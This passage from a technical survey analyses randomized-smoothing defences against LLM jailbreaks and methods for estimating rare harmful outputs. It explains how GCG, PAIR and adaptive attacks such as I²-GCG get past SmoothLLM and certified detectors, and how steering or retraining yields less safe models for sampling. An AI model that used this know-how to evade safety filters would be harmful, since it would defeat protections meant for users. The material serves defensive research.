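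The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each, by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a consecutive block. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The model answers every copy, and the judge labels each answer harmful or safe. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns one of the safe ones.

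Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, two open chat models from 2023. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, its success rate fell below 1% on both. With two copies, it was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent English until the target complies. The defence only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

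Random character changes also make models less accurate on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, smoothing over 20 copies with 5% of the characters altered lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier noise, some models replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges are known to count such replies as jailbreaks by mistake. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the character noise with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and ordinary performance.

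### The k-unstable assumption

Robey and colleagues also derived the probability that the defence succeeds, under an assumption about the attack. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the defender replaces M randomly chosen characters in each copy. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

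P(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

(The published formula has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), apparently a misprint.) A replacement drawn from an alphabet of v characters matches the old character with probability 1/v, so a few replacements change nothing. The probability α that a copy is safe is therefore

α = Σ P(i) × Pr(at least k of the i replacements change the character),

where the sum runs over all i from k upwards. The copies are independent, so the number of safe votes follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds with probability

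Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

For Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If the defender replaces 16 characters with ones drawn from an alphabet of 100, and k is 8, then α is about 0.78. With α rounded to 0.8, the probability that at least five of ten copies are safe is 0.994. Five are enough because a tie counts as safe.

Voting amplifies the more common outcome, which is not always the safe one. If α is 0.4, a vote over ten copies succeeds with probability 0.37, slightly worse than a single copy. If the suffix in the Llama 2 example can survive 11 changed characters instead of seven, α falls to about 0.09 and the defence succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts.

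The formula is correct for a given k, but k depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. The masking certificate for classifiers, by contrast, holds for any replacement of a given number of words. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for a suffix with a larger k. Robey and colleagues tried a version of this by running GCG on a differentiable substitute for the defence and transferring the suffixes it found, but these did no better than ordinary ones.

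Chen and colleagues had more success with a stronger attack, I²-GCG, which tests each candidate suffix on the complete defended system. On 50 harmful requests, SmoothLLM refused only 62% of the attacked prompts with Vicuna, 68% with Llama 2 and 64% with Llama 3. Their judge counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those replies may have been harmless. Even so, a failure rate of around one third is far higher than 1%. Chen and colleagues think even these refusal rates overstate the defence's strength, because the random changes make jailbreaks harder to find without removing them.

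### A gradual decline in attack success

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the k-unstable assumption directly. They started from 500 harmful requests, generated GCG and PAIR attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how many attacks still worked after k characters had changed. There was no sharp threshold. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, the success rate was approximately

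0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

After ten changes, about 2% of the attacks still worked. The exponential shape makes sense if a suffix depends on a few critical characters and each random change has some chance of hitting one. But the curve levels off at 1.3%, so under this fit no k satisfies the original assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if a random copy in which at least k suffix characters have changed is still a jailbreak with probability at most ε. Treating every copy with fewer changes as a jailbreak gives a lower bound:

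α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k changes fall in the suffix).

In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 0.05 at six changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 replacements, six or more replacements fall in the suffix with probability 0.978, and α is at least 0.929. The paper recommends ten copies, but by its own formula two would be enough, with a success probability of 0.995. Ten would fail about twice in 100,000 attempts.

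That last figure is hard to believe because of how ε was estimated. The definition concerns a single suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives in 5% of its copies, in which case a vote among ten copies almost always stops it. It could also mean that 5% of attacks survive in every copy and the rest in none, in which case the vote stops exactly 95% of attacks, however many copies the defender makes. The curve is the same in both cases. The 1.3% floor may well consist of attacks that survive in every copy, which an attacker would keep and reuse.

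The fitted values also depend on the kinds of noise and attack. When the defender replaces a consecutive block of characters, the floor for GCG on Llama 2 is 4.3%, and reducing ε to 0.05 takes 28 changed characters, compared with 24 in the worked case. The success rate of PAIR attacks falls more slowly and levels off higher, as expected if these attacks persuade through the meaning of the text. The revised formula is more realistic than the original, but it still applies only to attacks that resemble those in the sample and come from people who do not adapt to the defence.

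### Certified Semantic Smoothing

A certificate that makes no assumption about the attack has to limit how much of the prompt the attacker can change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method separates the user's N tokens from the fixed part of the prompt, such as the developer's instructions and the formatting around the user's message. It then makes copies of the prompt, each with the fixed part and k randomly chosen user tokens. A vote over the copies decides whether the system treats the prompt as safe or harmful.

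Hiding a token from a chat model is awkward because most chat models were not trained with a blank symbol to replace it, and deleting it shifts the positions of all later tokens. Cheng and colleagues instead use the attention mask, which controls which earlier positions each position can draw on when the model computes its activations. If no position can draw on a hidden token, that token can't affect the answer, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Ordinary chat models handle such sparse prompts badly, so Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune theirs on prompts with a random share of the tokens hidden, training it to give the correct safety label or refusal from the remaining tokens.

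With Llama 3 8B and 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. It isn't clear what these accuracy figures measure. Cheng and colleagues say they measure ordinary ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but in another table they report an MMLU score of 67.9% at the same setting.

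The certificate has a more serious problem. As with RanMASK, P₀ is the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. According to the published theorem, the vote cannot change if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀.

A small example shows that this is too weak. Take a prompt of ten tokens and keep one in each copy, which gives ten possible copies. Suppose six of them lead to the label "harmful" and four to "safe", so p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.4. An attacker changes four tokens. Then P₀ is 0.6 and the right-hand side is −0.2, so the lead of 0.2 easily satisfies the condition. But if all four changed tokens are among the six that produced "harmful", the attacker can switch all four votes to "safe", leaving two votes for "harmful" and eight for "safe".

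The proof in the paper's own appendix arrives at the correct result,

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀),

which is the standard masking condition. In the example, this requires a lead of 0.8. The next line of the proof then asserts that substituting the formula for P₀ yields the inequality in the theorem, which it does not. The error also appears in the algorithm that computes the radius. A later proposition in the same appendix uses the correct form.

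The difference is large at the settings Cheng and colleagues used. As with RanMASK, the defender has to hide more than half of the text to certify anything, so a defender who keeps 70% of the tokens cannot certify even one edit. The table compares the published median radii with the largest radius that the correct condition allows in a long prompt, even if every copy gets the same label.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Published median radius | Largest possible radius |
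|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

The misprinted condition doesn't fully explain the published radii either. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, which puts the lower limit for p_A at 0.99993 even when the vote is unanimous. With 70% of the tokens kept, the misprinted condition then allows at most seven edits, but the average radius in the main results is 14.6 for the same setting under GCG.

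None of these radii should be relied on. The drop in attack success was measured separately and does not depend on the theorem, so masking combined with tuning may still be a good practical defence against the three attack programs tested. The paper also describes its attacker as free to insert and delete tokens, but the proof, like RanMASK's, covers only substitutions.

### Certifying a harmfulness detector

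Chen and colleagues applied the masking condition correctly, but to a detector instead of the chat model's replies. The defender hides each token of the prompt independently with probability β and averages the detector's score over the copies. If that average is p_A, an attacker who changes d tokens can lower it at most to

p_A − (1 − βᵈ).

They also tested noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. The certificate for random replacement is slightly stronger than the one for hiding at the same p_A, and the difference disappears as the vocabulary grows. Both bounds are the best possible given only p_A.

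On the harmful requests, the average certified radius for a detector built on GPT-4o was 2.00 tokens with hiding and 2.02 with random replacement. For Vicuna, it was about 1 token. Each certificate used a million copies of the prompt and depended on an extremely low alarm threshold. The system treats a prompt as harmful if its average score exceeds 0.000046, which is 46 alarms per million copies when the detector answers yes or no.

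The radius depends strongly on the threshold. With β = 0.1, as in this experiment, and a detector that raises the alarm on every masked copy, the bound is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 after four changes, which is above the threshold, and 0.00001 after five, which is below it. With a majority vote, the threshold would be 0.5, and a single change would put the bound below it. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six representative cases with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius was zero.

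The guarantee holds for a detector with a low threshold, which makes false alarms more likely because the detector blocks a harmless prompt if even a tiny share of its copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking it on harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and they note that this does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

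They also certified changes towards the end of a prompt, where GCG puts its suffix. The defender appends 20 repetitions of a padding string and applies noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. For Llama 3, the average radius was 6.57 tokens with hiding and 6.41 with random replacement. This radius counts substitutions within the padded region and is not a limit on the length of an arbitrary suffix.

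### Images and mixed inputs

Vision-language models accept both images and text, and an attacker can add faint noise to an image to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The defender can again use Gaussian noise. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the text fixed, add noise to the image and have a judge label each reply, so that Cohen and colleagues' radius applies. The labels can be "harmful" and "harmless", or a robot's commands. For open-ended answers, the judge compares each new reply with the earlier ones and adds a vote to any earlier reply with the same meaning.

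The judge makes mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues correct for them. Suppose it mislabels a share ε of the replies in each direction. If the true share of harmless replies is p, the judge labels a share q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε as harmless, so

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. If q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender can ignore the judge's errors and still get a valid radius.

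This conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. If only 45% of the replies are harmless, a judge that labels one in ten harmful replies as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake will label 50.5% as harmless, and the majority label will be wrong. Real judges may well err in this direction, particularly if the attacker can influence the wording of the reply. Without the symmetry assumption, the proof still covers the judge's label, but not whether the reply is harmless. The same limit applies to every method here that uses a judge.

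Image smoothing is comparatively fast because the copies can run in parallel. On four data-centre GPUs, LLaVA 1.6 took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. Using 100 copies gave roughly 60% of the radius obtained with 1,000, which seems a reasonable trade for the time saved. Seferis and colleagues leave noisy prompts as an open problem.

An attacker who can alter the image can usually alter the text as well. Separate certificates for the two do not cover an attack on both, since each holds only if the other input stays the same. The attacker can use up part of the vote's margin with the image and the rest with the text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* derives a joint certificate by ranking every noisy text-image pair by how much more or less likely the attack makes it, the same Neyman–Pearson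 argument as in the Gaussian case. The tests used a safety filter on 400 memes whose text and image each pass as safe but are unsafe together.

The joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignores attacks on the image. For changes to arbitrary tokens, the joint certificate averaged 0.33 and the other 1.02, so a typical joint certificate did not cover one edit. These averages include only the 100 memes on which at least one method certified something, and would be lower across all 400. Almost no certificates covered five or more appended tokens. The filter used the same alarm threshold of 0.000046. With 10,000 copies per input, the full calculation took about 500 seconds on a current data-centre GPU, and a faster version that gives smaller radii took 44 seconds.

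### Edit counts and real jailbreaks

GCG attacks usually append 20 tokens. In Robey and colleagues' data, the suffix averaged 95 of the 168 characters in a Llama 2 prompt and 106 of 179 for Vicuna, more than half of the text in both cases. The valid certificates cover changes of only about two tokens anywhere in a prompt, or six near the end. PAIR may rewrite the entire request, which puts its prompts far outside these radii.

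Certificates give a lower limit on the distance to the nearest failure and attacks give an upper limit, both measured in tokens instead of standard deviations. For typical harmful requests, the certificates put the distance at more than about two edits. I²-GCG found failures within 20 appended tokens for 12% to 20% of requests when the defender randomly hid or replaced tokens. This range is wide, though the comparison is loose because the certificates concern a detector and the attack results concern chat models.

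Better mathematics would not close the gap completely, because a few edits can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues marked the tokens that carry each request's harmful meaning, and estimated that an attacker could change 2.12 tokens on average before the request might become harmless. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target to be harmful, two edits can remove both, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. A correct detector therefore cannot have a radius of 20 arbitrary edits around a short request. The radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is already close to the estimated limit of 2.12.

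Longer requests raise the limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, it rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama 3 reached only about 6.8, because noise that treats all tokens alike hides the important ones as often as the rest. Even an attacker who can only append text can change a request's meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that a suffix asking the model to refuse and explain the danger could make a harmful request harmless, and that takes far fewer than 20 tokens.

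## The most probable failing prompt

Counting edits doesn't distinguish between prompts at the same distance, but a probability distribution over prompts can rank them. The most probable failing prompt is a natural counterpart of the design point. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so a most probable failing prompt exists whenever any prompt with positive probability fails. It is better defined than the design point in one respect, because the probability of a prompt doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates as a probability density does.

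The most probable failing prompt may be impossible to find in practice, though. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody has a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash under random inputs is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

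The most probable failing prompt also depends on the distribution. If every token in a 20-token prompt is equally likely to be any of the 50,000 in the vocabulary, all 10⁹⁴ prompts are equally probable. If a language model generates the prompts, each further token usually lowers the probability, so the most probable failing prompt tends to be short, whatever causes the failure. If the prompts come from a log of real users' messages, it is the most common message that causes a failure. A developer would want to fix that failure, but the message might account for very few of the failures in the log.

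### An example with twenty tokens

Suppose that each of 20 tokens is "bad" with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and that the system fails if five or more are bad. Each additional bad token makes a pattern 99 times less likely, so the most probable failing patterns have exactly five. One such pattern has probability

0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ = 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 of them, all equally probable. The probability of failure is

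P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 20, ≈ 1.37 × 10⁻⁶.

Each of the most probable failing patterns therefore accounts for about 1/16,000 of the failure probability. An individual prompt accounts for far less, because each pattern covers about 10⁸⁴ prompts if 500 of 50,000 equally likely tokens are bad.

The earth slope's design point was useful even though it had probability zero, like any single point in a continuous space. The boundary was almost flat, so the point's distance from the origin determined the probability of everything beyond the boundary. The most probable failing pattern doesn't determine P in this way. If the system failed only when the first five tokens were all bad, the most probable failing pattern would still have probability 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹, but P would be 10⁻¹⁰, almost 14,000 times smaller than before.

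Importance sampling still works well here. Raise the probability of a bad token from 0.01 to 0.25, and 59% of draws fail. A failing draw with k bad tokens gets the weight

(0.01/0.25)ᵏ × (0.99/0.75)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

which is 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ for k = 5. About 370 draws give a relative error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 73 million.

Sampling around one failing pattern works much worse. Suppose the first five tokens are each bad with probability 0.99 and the rest stay at 0.01. A run of 1,000 draws then typically returns about 7 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 200 times too low, even though 96% of draws fail, up from 59%. The estimate is low because the run almost never produces failures with most of the bad tokens outside the first five positions. It is unbiased only because an extremely rare draw with an enormous weight would eventually make up the difference.

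### What carries over is the tilt

Moving a Gaussian's centre to the design point is already a form of exponential tilting, as the shifted density shows:

φ(u − u*) = φ(u) × exp(u*·u) × exp(−‖u*‖²/2).

Apart from a constant, the design point enters only through the score u*·u, which rewards displacement in the direction of u*.

Prompts have no centre to move, but they can have scores. Write p(x) for the original probability of a prompt x and s(x) for its score. The tilted distribution is

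q(x) = p(x) × exp(s(x)/T)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and the temperature T sets the strength of the tilt. In the 20-token example, let the score be the number of bad tokens and choose T so that each bad token multiplies a prompt's weight by 33. The odds of a bad token go from 1:99 to 1:3, which is exactly the change from 0.01 to 0.25. The tilted prompts have five bad tokens on average. They are centred on the failure boundary in the same sense as the shifted Gaussian, without favouring any of the 15,504 patterns.

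Tilting also has a counterpart of the reliability index. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over draws from q, measures how far a new distribution departs from the old one. Wu and Hilton note that the tilted distribution is the one that maximizes

average score − T × KL(q‖p),

so it buys a given average score at the smallest possible divergence. For a Gaussian shifted to the design point, the divergence is β²/2. For the tilted tokens, it is 11.9. In both cases, if the Gaussian's failure boundary is flat, no failing draw has a weight above exp(−KL), so P can't exceed that number. The token bound is 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, about five times the true value.

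So for tokens, the nearest failing *distribution* is more useful than the most probable failing prompt. The score is hard to choose, though. In the example we knew that failure meant five bad tokens, but we usually don't have that kind of knowledge about a language model.

### Searching for rare tokens

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, built two samplers that get the score from the model itself. They defined the unwanted behaviour narrowly, as a chosen target token t having the model's highest logit. They took the top-scoring token as the model's output, so the same prompt always gave the same result and only the choice of prompt was random.

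Wu and Hilton ran the tests on transformers with one, two and four layers, and on eight distributions of random prompts 21 to 34 tokens long. One distribution produced hexadecimal strings, another fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and others English or Spanish words. Apart from a few fixed tokens, the positions were independent, as in the example above. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They obtained the reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, and gave each method roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would usually produce none of these tokens.

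The simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It keeps the positions independent and tilts each one separately:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

The score sᵢ(v) estimates how much token v at position i raises the target's logit M_t. To calculate it, the method represents each token as a list of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary, which makes the logit differentiable with respect to the input. The score is the average gradient over prompts drawn from q:

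sᵢ(v) = E_q[∂M_t/∂xᵢ,ᵥ].

This definition is circular because q and the scores depend on each other. ITGIS therefore begins with all scores at zero and draws 256 prompts from the original distribution. It computes their gradients, updates a running average of the scores, and draws the next 256 prompts from the newly tilted distribution. After 256 rounds, it averages the importance-sampling estimates from all the rounds.

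If every bad token raised the target's logit by the same amount, ITGIS would reproduce the solution to the 20-token example. The scores would also help somewhat with diagnosis by showing which tokens matter at which positions, much as the slope's design point showed where the soil was weak. But they only capture each token's separate contribution. Wu and Hilton mention a model whose target logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same. Sampling the two positions independently can make such pairs common by favoring one token in both places, but it then misses the matching pairs made of other tokens.

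Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the logit of the whole prompt as the score:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z.

This allows for any interaction between tokens, but q no longer splits into separate distributions from which a program can draw. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the space of prompts. At each step it does the following:

- It picks a random position i and calculates the gradient g of the target logit there.
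- It proposes a replacement token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) × exp(g_v/T).
- It accepts the new prompt x′ with probability min(1, r), where r = q(x′)h(x|x′)/(q(x)h(x′|x)), and h(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.

The unknown Z cancels in r. The acceptance rule ensures that the walk, if it runs long enough, visits prompts in proportion to q. The proposal is an adaptation of GCG, the jailbreak program that SmoothLLM was built to stop. GCG looks for one prompt that works, whereas MHIS needs a representative sample of such prompts. It discards the first third of its steps and gives every later prompt that produces the target a weight of

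p(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−M_t(x)/T).

(The published pseudocode has this ratio upside down, apparently a misprint.) The same samples also give an estimate of Z, which is the reciprocal of the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) under q.

To compare an estimate P̂ with the reference value P, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The averages over the eight distributions were:

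| Model | Best constant guess | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both samplers also did better on average than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, a method from the same paper that extrapolates from activations instead of searching for prompts. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. Which sampler did better depended on the kind of prompt. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that follow a repeating pattern, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. For Spanish words, ITGIS had the lower loss, 1.66 compared with 2.19 for MHIS.

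Even the best average loss in the table, 1.37, is not very good, since a single estimate would incur it by being almost ten times too high or 3.7 times too low. The losses also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The samplers often returned zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate through a curve, ax^c + b, before scoring it, and fitted the constants to the reference probabilities of the other target tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application. When they reran the tests without the curve, ITGIS and MHIS often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

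This objection seems right to me in substance, but it applies only to the fit's effect on the score. The fit does not change the samplers' ability to find failing prompts.

 The reference values are uncertain too, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 2³² prompts.

Both samplers have to find a failing prompt before they can estimate anything. An estimate of zero from either one means that it found none, and the hash example shows why that can't count as evidence of safety.

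### A Gaussian behind the prompt

Another way to get a design point is to generate the prompts from a Gaussian in the first place. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers and turn it into a prompt of 40 tokens. For each position ℓ, they compute

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

and take the token whose embedding is nearest. The embeddings come from a small "surrogate" model, with mean μ and covariance C. Q is a random map from 200 dimensions to the size of an embedding, and R_ℓ is a random rotation that differs between positions. Eshra and colleagues draw Q and the rotations once and then keep them fixed, so each z always gives the same prompt.

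The space of z has an origin, a standard normal density and a failure region, so the failing point nearest the origin is a design point in the original engineering sense. Each sequence of tokens corresponds to a convex cell with flat sides in this space, and the sequence's probability is the standard normal probability of that cell.

The nearest failing point need not belong to the most probable failing prompt. Suppose z is one-dimensional and only two prompts fail, one occupying the interval from 1 to 1.01 and the other everything above 1.5. The nearest failing point is 1, but the second prompt is almost 30 times more probable than the first. The usual search for a design point would also have no slope to follow, because the model's response is constant within each prompt's cell and jumps at the edges.

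Eshra and colleagues avoid both problems by using subset simulation, an engineering method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. They estimated how often a prompt makes a model generate at least 20,000 tokens. For Qwen3-14B, with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, they started from 1,000 random prompts. The top tenth produced at least 330 tokens each. Random walks from that tenth, restricted to z whose responses were at least that long, gave a new set of 1,000 prompts. The top tenth of the new set produced at least 562 tokens, and after another round 39.4% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.0039, from 2,800 model calls.

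With the same surrogate, the probability was 1.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, and Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts tried. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a probability of 0.00034 at high reasoning effort and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had one of 0.013 at its highest setting. (Those two models sampled their replies at random, so their figures mix randomness in the prompt with randomness in the output. The open models always chose the top-scoring token.)

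The probability depends heavily on how the prompts are generated. For Nemotron Nano 9B, it was 0.545 with the model's own embeddings and 0.0093 with those of Qwen3-0.6B. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, increasing the dimension of z from 200 to 400 raised it from 0.0033 to 0.013. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates of failure in use. The same must hold for any reliability index calculated in this space, because the Gaussian is a device for generating strings of tokens and doesn't describe anyone's uncertainty about real prompts.

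### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Because chat models usually sample their replies, several groups in 2026 fixed the prompt and estimated the probability of a rare reply. Replies are also strings of tokens, so the same reasoning applies. The model gives the exact probability p(y) of any reply y, so there is no need to invent a distribution.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one reply per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave several safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the top-scoring token. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

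Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, tilt the distribution of replies directly. For a score φ(y), they sample from

p_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(−λφ(y))/Z(λ),

using several values of λ and combining the samples, a technique called umbrella sampling. To move from one reply to the next, they cut the current text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with 100-token continuations of a fixed opening about a rhinoceros. One of the scores was a readability index, which made text too difficult for children the rare event.

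The other score was the log-probability of the reply. With φ = log p, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(y)^(1−λ), so a negative λ favours the most probable replies. Dorman and colleagues treat both the most and the least probable replies as rare events. For example, if a model gives its most probable token a probability of 0.5 at each of 100 steps, the most probable reply consists entirely of these tokens and has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹, while a typical reply contains about 50 of them. The most probable reply is therefore untypical, like the point at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

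Angell and colleagues draw replies from a less safe version of the model, rather than tilting by an explicit score, and weight each harmful reply by p(y)/q(y). They make the less safe version by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during generation. The vector is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless examples. Too much steering produces replies that the original model would hardly ever generate, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore blend the two models' token probabilities and switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by the cross-entropy method, which uses weighted harmful replies from a trial run to search for the candidate distribution closest to the ideal one.

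The resulting estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴, whereas ordinary sampling with the same number of replies would most likely find no failures.

The danger is the one in the 20-token example, that the sampling distribution covers only some of the ways to fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts that make this precise. Let r be the share of draws from q that fail. The relative variance of an estimate from N draws is

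(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how much the mix of failures under q differs from the mix under the original model. For the tokens with a bad rate of 0.25, the two terms are 0.71 and 2.99. For the sampler built around a single pattern, the first term is only 0.04, but the second is about 10¹⁵. Ordinary sampling has a total of 730,000, so concentrating on one failing pattern is far worse than doing nothing clever at all. The sample itself often gives no warning, because the failures responsible for the variance are the ones it doesn't contain.

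Yang and colleagues make their sampling distribution by retraining the model. At each step they adjust its weights to increase a differentiable stand-in for the failure, such as the probability of certain tokens, and penalize departures from the original model. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they can start without examples of the failure. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

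Even with that much efficiency, the estimates have wide errors. With 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. The stand-in also has to cover every important way to fail, since the penalty can't recover failures that the training never favoured. On the same kind of test, Dorman and colleagues' sampler found no failures below a probability of about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its small steps, which rarely cross from one group of failing replies to another.

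*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a different technique from physics. It runs many partial replies in parallel, uses the model's activations to measure their progress towards the event, copies those that seem to be approaching it, and thins out the rest, adjusting the weights to compensate. For one event with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, the average estimates ranged from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the layer and settings. These estimates are within a factor of two of that probability, which would be accurate enough for most purposes.

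Extrapolating between two models also avoids the need for weights. The method mixes the logits of a safety-trained model and a version with its refusals removed, in proportions α and 1 − α. At α = 0 the mixture complies with most harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, once the compliance rate is below one half, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α increases. Measuring the rate where compliance is common and extending the line to α = 1 therefore gives an estimate for the original model. These estimates separated requests that the model occasionally answers from those it never answered in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. This tests only how well the method ranks requests, so the estimated probabilities may still be inaccurate.

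The straight line is an empirical finding, and it might not hold if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model leaks a password in plain text once in a million replies and in coded form once in 100,000, while the unsafe version only ever leaks it in plain text. As α increases, plain leaks will become rarer in the mixtures, and extrapolating the line will give a rate of one in a million. The true rate is 11 times that, because the original model also leaks the password in coded form.

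### When the wording changes too

Rewording a request can greatly change the probability that a model answers it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the riskiest rewrite. The first estimate is too small to check by ordinary sampling, and may be low partly because the steered model missed some kinds of harmful reply. But changes of several orders of magnitude were common, and in ordinary sampling the wordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies sooner.

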